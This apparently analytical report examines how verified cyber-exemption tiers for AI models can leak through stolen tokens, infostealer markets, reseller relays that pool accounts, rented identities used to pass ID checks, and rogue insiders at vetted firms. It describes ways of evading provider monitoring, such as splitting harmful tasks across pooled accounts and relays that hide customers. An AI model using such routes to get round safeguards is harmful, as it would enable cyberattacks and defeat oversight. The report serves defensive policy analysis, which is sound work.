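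People with access to sensitive systems also expose credentials by mistake. Krebs on Security reported in July 2025 that an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency, who had access to Social Security databases, had leaked an API key for the AI company xAI. In May 2026 it reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had kept a public archive containing credentials to highly privileged government cloud accounts. A background check would probably not have predicted either leak.

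### The trade in stolen sessions

Thieves get session tokens mostly from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, tokens and keys from an infected computer and sends them to its operator. Operators sell the stolen data as "logs", one for each machine, and give some away as advertising. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, published in September 2026, analyzed a free batch of logs from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, posted on the messaging app Telegram on August 2. One log included the ChatGPT session data of someone in Israel who had downloaded a malicious copy of a strategy game.

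Okta, which sells login security, found 561 Anthropic session tokens from 404 of the machines, about 7% of the total. When the batch came out, 164 of the tokens had not expired. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them OpenAI's. Among these and other tokens in a related format, 1,843 were unexpired. The Google and Microsoft totals were far higher, but they are weak evidence about AI because they cover every service those companies offer, including email.

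An unexpired token may still fail, because the service may have logged the user out or may block connections from unfamiliar places. But the whole batch contained only 24 API keys that still worked, for four AI services, so sessions seem to be more exposed than keys, at least on personal computers.

A batch like this is random, so a thief would need luck to find a verified account in it. Markets that let buyers search by victim reduce the need for luck. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) describes a shop, discovered by the security company Hudson Rock, that sells each log with a description of the machine's apparent owner, employer and most valuable accounts. Buyers can search the descriptions in plain language. Prices start at $0.25. The log from a front-desk computer at a Canadian eye clinic, with 11 saved passwords and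 574 browser cookies (small files, some of which hold session tokens), cost $10.

A buyer could presumably search for employees of penetration-testing firms in the same way, though Markovic gives no example. Some of the logs came from machines infected within the previous 24 hours. Hudson Rock matched several logs to its own records, so the stolen data is real, but it did not verify the size of the stock or confirm that anyone had bought any.

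### What a passkey stops

OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber program to log in with a hardware-backed passkey since September 1, 2026. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but they lose their exemption. The device answers a challenge from the real website without revealing its secret, so a fake site collects nothing it can reuse. This protects against both stolen passwords and phishing sites that relay a real login.

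A passkey doesn't protect the session after login. The browser then holds a session token, which an infostealer can copy from a passkey user's computer as easily as from anyone else's. Okta says that passkeys in general make password theft harder but don't stop an attacker from using a stolen session token or API key.

Several defenses protect the token itself. In 2024 Google added App-Bound Encryption to Chrome to better protect sensitive data, but malware developers quickly found ways around it. A newer method, device-bound session credentials, ties a token cryptographically to one computer so that it won't work on another. Chrome has supported it on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to add support too, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage. The method also wouldn't stop malware that operates the victim's own browser, because that browser runs on the computer the token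 is tied to.

Providers and employers can also watch for sessions that suddenly move to a new device or country, or accept connections only from known networks. Criminals can use browsers and relay services that imitate the victim's device and location, which weakens this monitoring more than the network restrictions.

A more basic precaution is to keep malware off the machine, but Anthropic explicitly requires managed devices with malware protection only for Specialized Access. Organizations with Red Team Access must attest that they control the devices their testers use, and individuals with Defense Access may well be using a shared home computer.

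### Shorter-lived keys

Anthropic has gone further on API keys. Defense Access currently allows only keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will allow no API keys and will require a second factor that resists phishing. The two higher tiers already require organizations to turn API keys off. Claude Console, the company's platform for developers, enforces this automatically by denying the exemption to any workspace that breaks the rule. That is stronger than the attestations Anthropic relies on for many other requirements, such as background checks.

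A seven-day limit would make most of the keys in *Keys on Doormats* useless, because they were exposed for a year on average. If a key leaks at a random moment in its week, the thief has an average of three and a half days to use it. The limit therefore helps a lot with old keys in forgotten files, but much less against someone who is already looking, since the thieves in Google's case made half a million requests in under eight hours.

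Anthropic recommends replacing permanent keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves where it is running and receives a temporary credential. This leaves no permanent key for a developer to publish or anyone else to steal, but an intruder who controls the server can probably still obtain temporary credentials until the break-in ends.

Anthropic also limits the damage a single stolen key can do. On Claude Console, the exemption applies only to workspaces that an administrator selects, and never to the default workspace. If a company runs its customer-service chatbot in a workspace without the exemption, a key stolen from the chatbot would still be subject to the ordinary safeguards.

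Google and Okta also recommend spending caps, which would have prevented the million-dollar bills. But caps are a poor defense for an exemption, because they only stop heavy use. LLMjackers need that volume to make money, and it eventually shows up on an invoice. Someone who wants a single exploit from a Red Team account could get it while using the model less than a tester does on an ordinary day, and the owner might never notice the charge.

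## How do sharing and resale spread access to one account?

Some owners willingly give other people access to their accounts, which passkeys and short-lived keys do little to prevent. How far the access spreads depends on whether the owner is helping a colleague, doing a friend a favor, selling the account, or supplying a business that has hundreds of customers.

### Colleagues, friends and buyers

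The mildest case is a shared login inside an approved firm. Two testers use one account, perhaps because the firm has run out of seats. Both work for the firm the provider checked, so the exemption hasn't spread outside it. But if one of them misuses the model, the provider's records show only the account, and the firm may not be able to work out who typed the request.

An approved user can also run requests for a friend by typing them in and sending back the answers. The user shares no credentials, and the session comes from their usual device and location. The provider could notice only if the requests looked unusual for that user.

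When a holder sells an account, the device, location and type of work may all change on the same day, which gives the provider a fair chance of noticing. But repeating the identity check won't expose the sale if the seller stays in touch with the buyer and completes the check for them.

Some resellers pool dozens or hundreds of accounts behind a single interface, according to Lenhard (2026) in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*. Some of the accounts come from AI companies and others from consumer apps built on their models. Merchants who specialize in opening accounts in bulk supply the pools, which sell capacity to shops that deal with the public. Many operators run both a pool and a shop.

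### How pooling hides the users

A shop of this kind is called a relay or, in China, a transfer station. It forwards its customers' prompts much as Storm-2139's servers did, but through the accounts in its pool. The provider therefore sees the relay's network address instead of the customer's (Qian, 2026, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*). Any name or payment card on file belongs to whoever opened the account.

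Suppose 300 customers share 50 accounts, and the relay assigns each request to an account at random. A customer who sends 100 requests leaves about two on each account, mixed in with other customers' requests. An analyst who read one account's entire history would see only about 2% of that customer's requests and nothing to identify them as the same person's. This makes a harmful task that has been split into innocent-looking steps even harder to detect, because the steps end up on different accounts.

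The provider can detect more by comparing accounts, since pooled accounts may share payment details, timing or phrasing. This works best against a customer who sends thousands of similar prompts, and is much less likely to pick out one person who wants a single exploit.

The relay's operator can also read and keep everything that passes through it. Qian reports claims by Chinese developers that some operators make their real profit by selling these logs, though nobody has verified how common that is. If a relay carried requests from a verified account, both the operator and the customer would have a copy of every exploit the model wrote.

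### The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) describes the largest published case of pooled access. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. It is normal for a company to do this with its own models, but Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude without permission, through over 16 million exchanges.

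| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts were after | What linked them to the developer, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies on political topics | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
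| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by AI agents | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fit its product plans |

The totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which probably wouldn't look strange for someone who uses a model at work. But Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so those accounts must have averaged thousands each.

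Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers got around this by going through commercial resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned one, another took its place. The network also mixed the developers' traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic didn't say how many of the network's accounts were among the 24,000.

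Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Evidently, a customer of a large reseller can start using a new model quickly.

When TechInformed covered the accusation, none of the three companies had responded publicly or answered reporters' questions. The replies later in the year were to a different accusation, which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made in July. He said Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported that Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied mockingly that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days. (July 1 was when Fable 5 returned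 after the June shutdown, not when it was first released.) China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the US claims as baseless and said that American companies distill Chinese models, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

Readers have to take Anthropic's word for the February figures, because it published its conclusions without the records behind them. Anthropic also competes with all three companies. Qian doesn't dispute the figures but thinks Anthropic and the White House are wrong to believe that the Chinese labs set up the resellers for distillation. Qian describes the labs as a handful of customers in a much larger market that also serves students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. The unrelated requests that Anthropic found in the 20,000-account network fit this view.

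### What carries over to verified tiers

The resellers in the February case used ordinary accounts to get around regional limits, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that any of those accounts had an exemption. The figures show how many accounts a reseller can collect when they are fairly easy to open, but not how many approvals it could collect under a program that examines an applicant's identity and work.

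Anthropic said it had since tightened verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often. So some of these people already had practice at getting past checks meant for security researchers, though they may only have wanted a cheap account.

A relay could hide its customers equally well behind verified accounts. A reseller wouldn't need 20,000 of them, since one approved account can serve many outsiders until it reaches its usage limit. That account would be conspicuous, though, because it would show a mix of work that no single tester would plausibly do. Anthropic's restrictions on API keys would also make resale harder, because they remove the most convenient way to connect an account to a relay. Lenhard found that pools already draw on consumer apps, which suggests that resellers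 could adapt.

### Prices in China

Chinese resellers mostly sell tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill for (not session tokens). Qian found that they usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1, and put the typical discount at 70–90%. The cheapest of the 49 relays Lenhard tracked had a median discount of 97.8%, and the tenth cheapest was 94.1% below the official price. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

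Resellers can sell access below list price partly because they pay less than list price themselves. They collect free trial credits, buy other people's unused allowances, use corporate and educational discounts, and split a $200 flat-rate subscription among several customers. Some also use stolen credit cards, which makes the accounts nearly free, but Qian couldn't establish how common this is.

The trade isn't well hidden. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. This is one person's count of one building in a district full of universities and technology companies, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the city.

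### Rented identities in Russia

Claude is not officially available in Russia. In late October 2026, many Russian users began complaining that Anthropic asked them for documents and then blocked them when they sent Russian passports. A month later, middlemen were selling a way around the check, according to *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* (Antipov, 2026). At building sites and other workplaces in Russia, they recruited citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, where Claude is available. The recruits passed the check with their own documents and got part of the fee.

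Antipov gives the price as 4,000 to 5,000 rubles, or about $50 to $60. CNews' *В России расцвел хитрый бизнес по преодолению запрета россиянам пользоваться ИИ Claude* (2026) gives 5,000 to 10,000 rubles and cites the Telegram channel Baza. The two articles appeared on the same day and tell nearly the same story, so they may well have the same source. Antipov notes that the number of customers is unknown.

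Anthropic can still block a customer's account after a successful check if somebody uses it from Moscow, because its regional policy applies to anyone physically in an unsupported country, whatever passport they hold.

This part of the gray market is the most relevant to verified tiers because Defense Access for individuals also relies on a photo ID and sometimes a selfie. If the reports are right, hiring a willing stranger with a genuine document costs less than $120. The applicant would still have to describe security work convincingly, and neither article mentions anyone selling help with that.

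Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) estimated that buyers of gray-market access had brought Anthropic up to $2.3 billion. Even a fraction of that would be substantial revenue from accounts that Anthropic's own rules require it to close.

### How often buyers get cheated

Nobody has a reliable rate for the whole market. Two audits come closest by comparing what resellers delivered with what the official services delivered.

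In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 resale services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the team finished writing. The team then tested three popular services in depth, using a fingerprint check that compares a model's answers with the characteristic answers of known models. Of the 24 model offerings it tested, 11 failed the check, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

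In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Answers differed measurably from the official model's at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, a gap that large could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At one of these, the researchers could check the account balance and found they had paid for the extra tokens.

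Neither audit used a random sample. Wu and colleagues included only services with an English interface that accepted credit cards or PayPal, which left out much of the market that Qian and Lenhard describe. A difference in answers doesn't prove that a relay swapped the model, because altered instructions or settings can also change the answers. Still, a buyer who pays a tenth of the official price probably faces a substantial risk of getting something other than the model they ordered.

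Other sellers may deliver nothing usable. Белый (2026), in *Код вне доступа*, reported in November that fraudsters were selling Russians fake Claude accounts at inflated prices. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions*, describes more than 100 websites that charge up to $2,000 a year for AI subscriptions of doubtful origin. Some of these sites use the names of real products, such as GPT-6 Astra. Neither reports what share of buyers lost money.

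### Does anyone sell verified cyber access?

None of this reporting describes a seller who offers verified cyber access or gives reliable evidence that such sales take place. They may still happen, because the reporters and researchers were looking at cheap tokens and regional blocks and could easily have missed a few private sales of exemptions.

An advertisement for verified access wouldn't prove that the seller has it, because resellers often seem to misdescribe what they sell. A buyer could try a request that the public model refuses, but an answer wouldn't prove that the account had an exemption, because the seller might have substituted a different model with weaker safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that resold models sometimes scored nearly twice as high as the official ones on a measure of harmful answers.

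### What the contracts forbid

Both companies ban sharing. Anthropic's consumer terms, as Antipov summarizes them, forbid users to give anyone else their login details or the use of their account, and hold the owner responsible for what happens under it. OpenAI's terms for organizations in its cyber program are more detailed. OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian edition of the application page, gives them in English under the program's earlier name, Trusted Access for Cyber:

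- A customer may give access only to its own personnel, and only to those with a valid need for it.
- It may not share its approved credentials with third parties. Without OpenAI's written consent, it may not share or sell the capabilities to them either, which covers a user who keeps the password but runs other people's requests.
- It is "responsible for all activities that occur using the Approved Access Credentials."
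- It must tell OpenAI immediately if it knows of or reasonably suspects unauthorized use.
- If a third party has a claim against OpenAI because someone used the credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover the cost, including legal fees. The usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply, although government bodies are exempt where the law bars them from agreeing to this.

OpenAI may also suspend or end the access without a refund. For government users, additional terms rule out resale and proxying by name.

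Making the customer responsible for everything done through its account is a sensible answer to pooling. OpenAI may never find out which of 300 people typed a request, but it knows whose account the request came from, and these terms let it hold that customer responsible.

The consequences of renting out access deter customers more when they have more to lose. Suppose a security firm rents out its access, a criminal uses it to break into a hospital, and the hospital wins $5 million from OpenAI. OpenAI can demand that money from the firm, which has assets, insurance and a known address. The firm would also lose a tool its staff use every day, and probably some clients, since people hire security firms partly for their discretion. The income from renting out a login would be trivial compared with these losses.

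If an individual with $20,000 in savings had signed the same terms, OpenAI could recover only roughly $20,000, even with unlimited liability, and even less if the person lived somewhere OpenAI couldn't practically sue them. Renting out the account might also add meaningfully to their income. A small company set up to obtain access is in much the same position as that individual, since it can close.

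The threat also depends on someone tracing the harm back to the account, which is difficult if the only evidence is a piece of code. Resellers of ordinary accounts already break the providers' terms every day. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, 15 were anonymous, which helps to explain why the terms don't stop them.

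## What can a rogue employee of a vetted organization do?

A rogue employee already has the exemption through their employer, so they don't need a forged passport or a stolen session. In some cases, the AI company has never checked who the employee is. The employee can use the model against someone or sell its output.

### Who exactly has the provider approved?

In September 2026, Anthropic approved a company called Fintable for its cyber program. Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), attaches the exemption to an organization ID. The current three-tier program does the same for companies.

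Anthropic checks the photo ID of the person who applies, but it may know very little about the people an administrator adds later. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. All users must come from the team named in the application, but an in-house red team applies by giving its name, its leader's name and an approximate headcount. Unless Anthropic asks for more, it has no list of members to check new users against.

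Defense Access has no default limit on users, and Anthropic suggests it for developers and other employees whose work involves security. A Team plan can't restrict access to only some of its users, so if ten security engineers share a plan with 40 other people, all 50 get the exemption. Companies also don't have to attest to background checks for this tier. Anthropic therefore requires the least information about users in the tier that can reach the most people, which is defensible only because this tier's exemption is smaller.

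OpenAI also leaves customers to turn on access for approved users and groups, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Its contract includes "specific end user IDs" among the approved credentials, so OpenAI may have a better list of users than Anthropic does, but it can't tell from an ID whether the user is honest.

### What the software enforces and what the employer promises

Anthropic's software enforces some of its rules for organizations. For others, Anthropic relies on the employer:

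| Rule | Where it applies | What Anthropic relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of 75 or 25 users | Red Team, Specialized | Software that counts seats |
| API keys turned off | Red Team, Specialized | Software that denies the exemption to the workspace |
| Access only in selected workspaces or roles | Claude Console and Enterprise plans | Software settings |
| New users belong to the named team | Red Team, Specialized | The administrator |
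| Background checks | Red Team, Specialized | The organization's attestation |
| Devices under the organization's control | Red Team, Specialized | The organization's attestation |
| Malware protection on managed devices | Specialized | The organization's attestation |
| Advance authorization for every test | In-house and government red teams | The organization's confirmation |

Every administrator on Claude Console takes up a seat, and Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* warns that if an organization exceeds its seat limit, the assigned workspaces lose access until it is back under. An administrator therefore can't quietly add a 76th tester. However, the limit applies to users at any one time, so a firm with high staff turnover could give access to more than 75 people over a year.

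Most of the rules about individual testers depend on the employer. Anthropic's guide doesn't define a background check, so one company might search criminal records in every country where a tester has lived, while another just calls the tester's last employer. A company that lies about its checks risks losing access, but even one that checks thoroughly and attests to it honestly can still employ a criminal.

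OpenAI requires companies to enforce single sign-on for Red access, so employees log in through their employer's own system. Disabling someone's company login also cuts off their access, which should help with former employees but does not stop a current tester from misusing the model.

### Peter Williams and the stolen exploits

Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defense contractor L3Harris, develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Peter Williams stole eight exploit components from the company and sold them to a Russian broker that advertises itself as a supplier to the Russian government, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He rose to general manager of Trenchant during the period when he was stealing from it.

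His record would have reassured most employers. Lawfare reports that he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s. By 2016 he was at one of the companies that later became Trenchant. According to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which draws heavily on court documents, he first contacted the broker in April 2022, under a false name, and agreed to sell one component for $240,000.

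Trenchant kept its tools on a network with no internet connection. TechCrunch's *How an ex-L3 Harris Trenchant boss stole and sold cyber exploits* reports that the network also required multi-factor login and was open only to employees who needed it. Williams was one of them, and as a "super user" he could also see everyone's activity and the logs. He copied the tools onto a portable drive. Trenchant's controls were stricter than most of those AI companies require of their customers, but they were designed mainly to keep unauthorized people out.

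The FBI warned Trenchant in October 2024 that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. By then Williams had been selling them for two and a half years. Trenchant, which had just made him general manager, had him oversee the internal investigation. According to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), the investigation concluded that the secure network was intact, apart from a former employee's improper use of the internet. In February 2025, Williams suspended one of the company's developers on a video call. The company later fired the developer, who denies taking anything.

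Williams sold the last component in June 2025 for $500,000, days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. In August the agents showed him his contracts with the broker and records of the cryptocurrency payments, and he confessed. In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. He had received about $1.3 million, and he estimated that just two of the components had cost Trenchant about $35 million.

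A check at hiring would almost certainly have missed this, because there is no sign that Williams had done anything wrong before 2022. Regular reviews of his finances might have been more likely to catch it. He spent more than $700,000 on vacations in about three years, but he earned over $2.25 million from Trenchant in that time, so a reviewer could easily have seen the spending as merely extravagant.

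The more useful lesson is that the people with the most access need independent oversight. A firm repeats Trenchant's mistake if its AI administrator can grant access and is also the only person who reviews how staff use it. An AI provider can offer a check that nobody could offer Trenchant, because it normally keeps its own record of prompts and outputs outside the customer's control. That advantage may shrink, since Anthropic already exempts some organizations from data retention and plans to let eligible ones store the data in cloud systems they control.

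### The ransomware negotiators

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Companies hit by it often hire a specialist to bargain with the attackers, and Angelo Martino did this work for DigitalMint, a firm in Chicago. In 2023 he also helped the attackers by telling members of the BlackCat ransomware group what five of his clients were prepared to pay and how much their insurance would cover. The five paid a total of $75.3 million, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*. One of them, a nonprofit, paid nearly $26.8 million.

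Martino also carried out attacks with Kevin Martin, another DigitalMint negotiator, and Ryan Goldberg, who managed incident response at Sygnia. BlackCat supplied the ransomware in exchange for 20% of any payment, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. The three men attacked five more companies in 2023, starting in April. Only one company paid a ransom, of about $1.2 million.

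Martino needed his job to betray his clients, because the job gave him their secrets. The attacks depended more on what the men knew how to do. Prosecutors said that Goldberg looked for weaknesses and got into the victims' networks, while Martin copied the data and locked the systems, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Employee of Chicago cybersecurity firm brokered $75m in ransom payments* (2026). Goldberg's part is very close to a penetration tester's work, and it is the part in which an exempt model would have been most useful to them. (All of this happened before the current AI programs began.)

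DigitalMint learned of the scheme in April 2025, two years after it began, when the Justice Department told the company it was investigating Martino. The company suspended his access immediately. Goldberg tried to flee, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries. The sentencing announcements don't explain what first led investigators to the three men. Goldberg and Martin each received four years in April 2026. Martino received 70 months in July, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

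Vetting had a better chance of catching Martino than of catching Williams, because Martino was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022, according to CyberScoop, which cites court records. The Record reports that DigitalMint says both of its negotiators had been involved in ransomware schemes before they joined. But the company says it ran background checks, and an ordinary background check won't reveal a crime the police don't know about. Martino had worked in security since at least 2015, including at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, so his résumé would have looked good.

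Goldberg told FBI agents that he took part to get out of debt. A credit check might have shown that debt, but a firm that refused to hire anyone with large debts would turn away many honest people and still hire someone like Williams.

Requiring a colleague to sign off on every test also has a weakness, because the firm is assuming that the colleague isn't involved. Martin worked with Martino at DigitalMint and was his accomplice.

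### Why insiders are the hardest to spot

A rogue tester is harder to detect than a stolen or sold account, which may show a new device, location or type of work. The tester is the approved person, using the company's laptop to request the kind of exploit the firm told the provider it would write.

Suppose a tester at a vetted security firm asks for an exploit against software that hospitals use to manage appointments. The provider can see the request but doesn't know whether the firm has a hospital as a client. The employer knows its clients but may never read the prompts. Someone would have to check the request against the client list to notice that it had nothing to do with the firm's work. If the firm does have a hospital as a client, even that check might miss a tester who plans to attack a different hospital, because the same exploit may work against every hospital that runs the software.

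A rogue employee can also have the model write a new exploit. Trenchant learned of the theft because its own code turned up in a broker's hands. But the employer never had the new exploit, so nobody would miss it or recognize it if it appeared for sale. Providers can still look for unusual targets or amounts of use, but an employee who wants only one exploit doesn't have to change their normal work much to get it.

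OpenAI can expect only limited help from its rule that customers must report suspected misuse, including misuse by their own staff. Trenchant and DigitalMint both first heard about the problem from law enforcement, so neither would have had anything to report under such a rule until then.

### How common is this?

A provider would want to know what fraction of people with access deliberately misuse it each year. Criminal cases are a poor source for either the number who misuse it or the number who have it.

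These cases include only people who were caught, often late. Until August 2025, Williams would have counted as one of Trenchant's honest employees. Cases that reach court also tend to involve a lot of money, while an employer that catches a smaller abuse may fire the person and tell no one. A tester who accidentally publishes an API key has caused a leak, but counting that tester alongside Martino would make deliberate abuse look more common than it is.

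It's also unclear which group to use as the denominator. Two convicted negotiators could be an alarming share of DigitalMint's negotiators, but they are a tiny share of everyone who works in cybersecurity. The group that matters most for verified access is people at approved organizations whose work requires offensive tools, and its size is somewhere between those two. CyberScoop calls Martino's case "extreme, albeit rare" and gives no figure. That is probably right about a fraud of this size, but it doesn't help much in estimating how common smaller ones are.

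The number of rogue users a provider should expect depends heavily on the unknown rate of misuse. Suppose one user in 1,000 deliberately misuses the exemption each year, and users act independently. An organization with all 75 seats filled would then have about a 7% chance of at least one such user in a year, and 100 such organizations would average seven or eight between them. At a rate of one in 10,000, the 100 organizations would average fewer than one a year. The two cases don't show which rate is closer to the truth, and the DigitalMint case is a reason to doubt that users always act independently.

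Whatever the rate of rogue employees is, cutting the number of seats should reduce the expected number of rogue users roughly in proportion. An approved firm with 75 seats and 20 people who need them can therefore reduce its risk by leaving the other 55 empty.

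## What happens when approved users pass outputs to other people?

An approved user who gets a model to write an exploit can email a copy to someone who has no account. The provider may have a record of the model writing the exploit, but it doesn't see the email. Closing the user's account doesn't delete the recipient's copy, and the recipient can forward it to people who are just as hard to find. The provider has more control when an outsider uses an approved account, because every request goes through its servers, where it may notice the outsider and can cut them off.

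The provider probably couldn't demand the file back either. In an archived version of its customer terms, Anthropic agrees that the customer owns all outputs.

An output also gives the recipient less than an account would. If an exploit fails, someone with the account can ask the model to fix it or to write another for different software, while someone with only the file has to do that work without the model. How much the recipient benefits from the approved user's exemption therefore depends on what the output is and what they can do with it.

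### From patches to training data

The table takes the point of view of a recipient who wants to attack someone. The times are rough estimates.

| Output | What the recipient still needs | How quickly it loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Finished patch | The skill to work out which flaw it fixes and write an exploit | Over days or weeks, as people install it |
| Vulnerability report | The skill to write an exploit, or a model that will do it | Slowly until a patch exists, then quickly |
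| Working exploit | A vulnerable target and enough skill to run the code | Slowly until a patch exists, then quickly |
| Reusable tool | The skill to carry out the rest of the attack | Over months, as security products learn to detect it |
| General explanation | A target, a specific flaw and the code | Over years |
| Outputs used as training data | A very large number of them, computing power and people who can train a model | As better models come out |

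An attacker can learn about a flaw even from its patch, by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Anyone can do this with a published patch, so an approved user who passes one on shares almost none of the benefit of their exemption. An unpublished patch is more sensitive because it points to a flaw that users can't fix yet.

The step from a report to an exploit can be a large one. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, describes how a Microsoft team used an AI system to look for flaws in the Linux kernel. The team sent the kernel's developers 59 reports, which led to 38 fixes. It demonstrated eight exploits that give an ordinary user of a machine full control of it. Someone who had obtained all 59 reports would therefore still have had a lot of work to do. (The other flaws may also be exploitable, since eight is only the number of exploits the team demonstrated.)

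AI is making it easier to turn a vulnerability report into an exploit. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, a product announcement from November 2026, an attacker can now turn a vulnerability into a working exploit within hours. A report is therefore nearly as useful as an exploit to a recipient with a capable model that will write the code, but much less useful to someone whose model refuses.

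Once a flaw has a patch, the value of an exploit for it depends on how fast people install the patch. Microsoft reports that 38% of critical exposures from its monthly patches stay open for more than five days. Microsoft had a reason to emphasize the delay, because it was introducing a product that protects unpatched systems, but a thief with an exploit could evidently still find plenty of targets in the first week. Companies also have a growing number of flaws to patch. Microsoft patched 1,413 in October 2026, a record for one month (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*).

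An exploit for an unpatched flaw can keep its full value as long as nobody else finds the flaw. Exploits that depend on several flaws are more fragile. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, and that Google later fixed one of them. Anyone with an exploit that needed both would then have had to find another flaw to replace the fixed one, at least against updated browsers.

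An explanation of how a type of flaw arises stays true after developers fix every known example. But sharing it gives the recipient little of what the approved user's exemption allows, because the recipient still has to find a flaw and write the code to exploit it, and could probably have learned the same thing from a textbook.

Outputs passed on as training data could transfer the most capability, because a model trained on enough exempt answers might answer new requests without a provider monitoring them. The main obstacle is the number of exempt answers needed. The smallest of the February 2026 distillation campaigns used over 150,000 exchanges, through ordinary accounts. One approved tester sending 100 requests every working day would need about six years to collect that many. An organization with 75 such testers would need only 20 working days. Someone who wanted a narrower skill might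 need far fewer exchanges.

### What may leave with permission

Approved users have to share some outputs for their work to be useful. Clients pay a security firm to tell them what is wrong with their systems, and a researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software has to report it to the people who can fix it.

In June 2026, OpenAI already banned approved users from extending their access to outsiders, but its new partner program let members use GPT-5.5 with relaxed safeguards in the security products and services they sell, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. In August, OpenAI announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that it was expanding the program and that partners could use Daybreak Blue or Red, depending on the work. OpenAI kept the ban for everyone else.

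OpenAI and Anthropic each have one route for services and one for products:

| Route | Who or what operates the model | What reaches the customer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, managed service | Trained staff of the partner | The outcome of their work |
| OpenAI, product integration | The partner's product, within a limited workflow | Selected outputs, shown in the product |
| Anthropic, managed service | The approved firm's staff | Finished deliverables that the staff have reviewed |
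| Anthropic, constrained product | The firm's product, for defensive work only | The product's results, without the model's raw output |

A firm that applies to Anthropic names a security contact and has a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. The firm's constrained products may use only Defense Access, and Anthropic must be able to retain the data. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. For product integrations, OpenAI promises "bounded product workflows and curated outputs," which is a vaguer standard.

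In all four routes, the customer cannot choose what to ask the model. This restriction matters because much of an exemption's value comes from being able to request an exploit for any software the user wants. A client of a managed service gets only what the firm's staff choose to request and hand over.

The rules do much less to control the deliverable. A penetration tester's report normally explains how the tester got in, with enough evidence for the client's engineers to confirm it. That evidence may be a working exploit. Anthropic's guide doesn't say whether a reviewed deliverable may contain one. OpenAI says partners review findings and agree on the boundaries of each engagement with the client, but an exploit can fall within those boundaries. Once the client has the report, any employee who can open it can forward it.

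Anthropic counts coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells a software maker about a flaw privately before publishing it, as internal use if the researcher isn't working for a client. An approved researcher without a client can therefore report a flaw to the maker without applying for external use.

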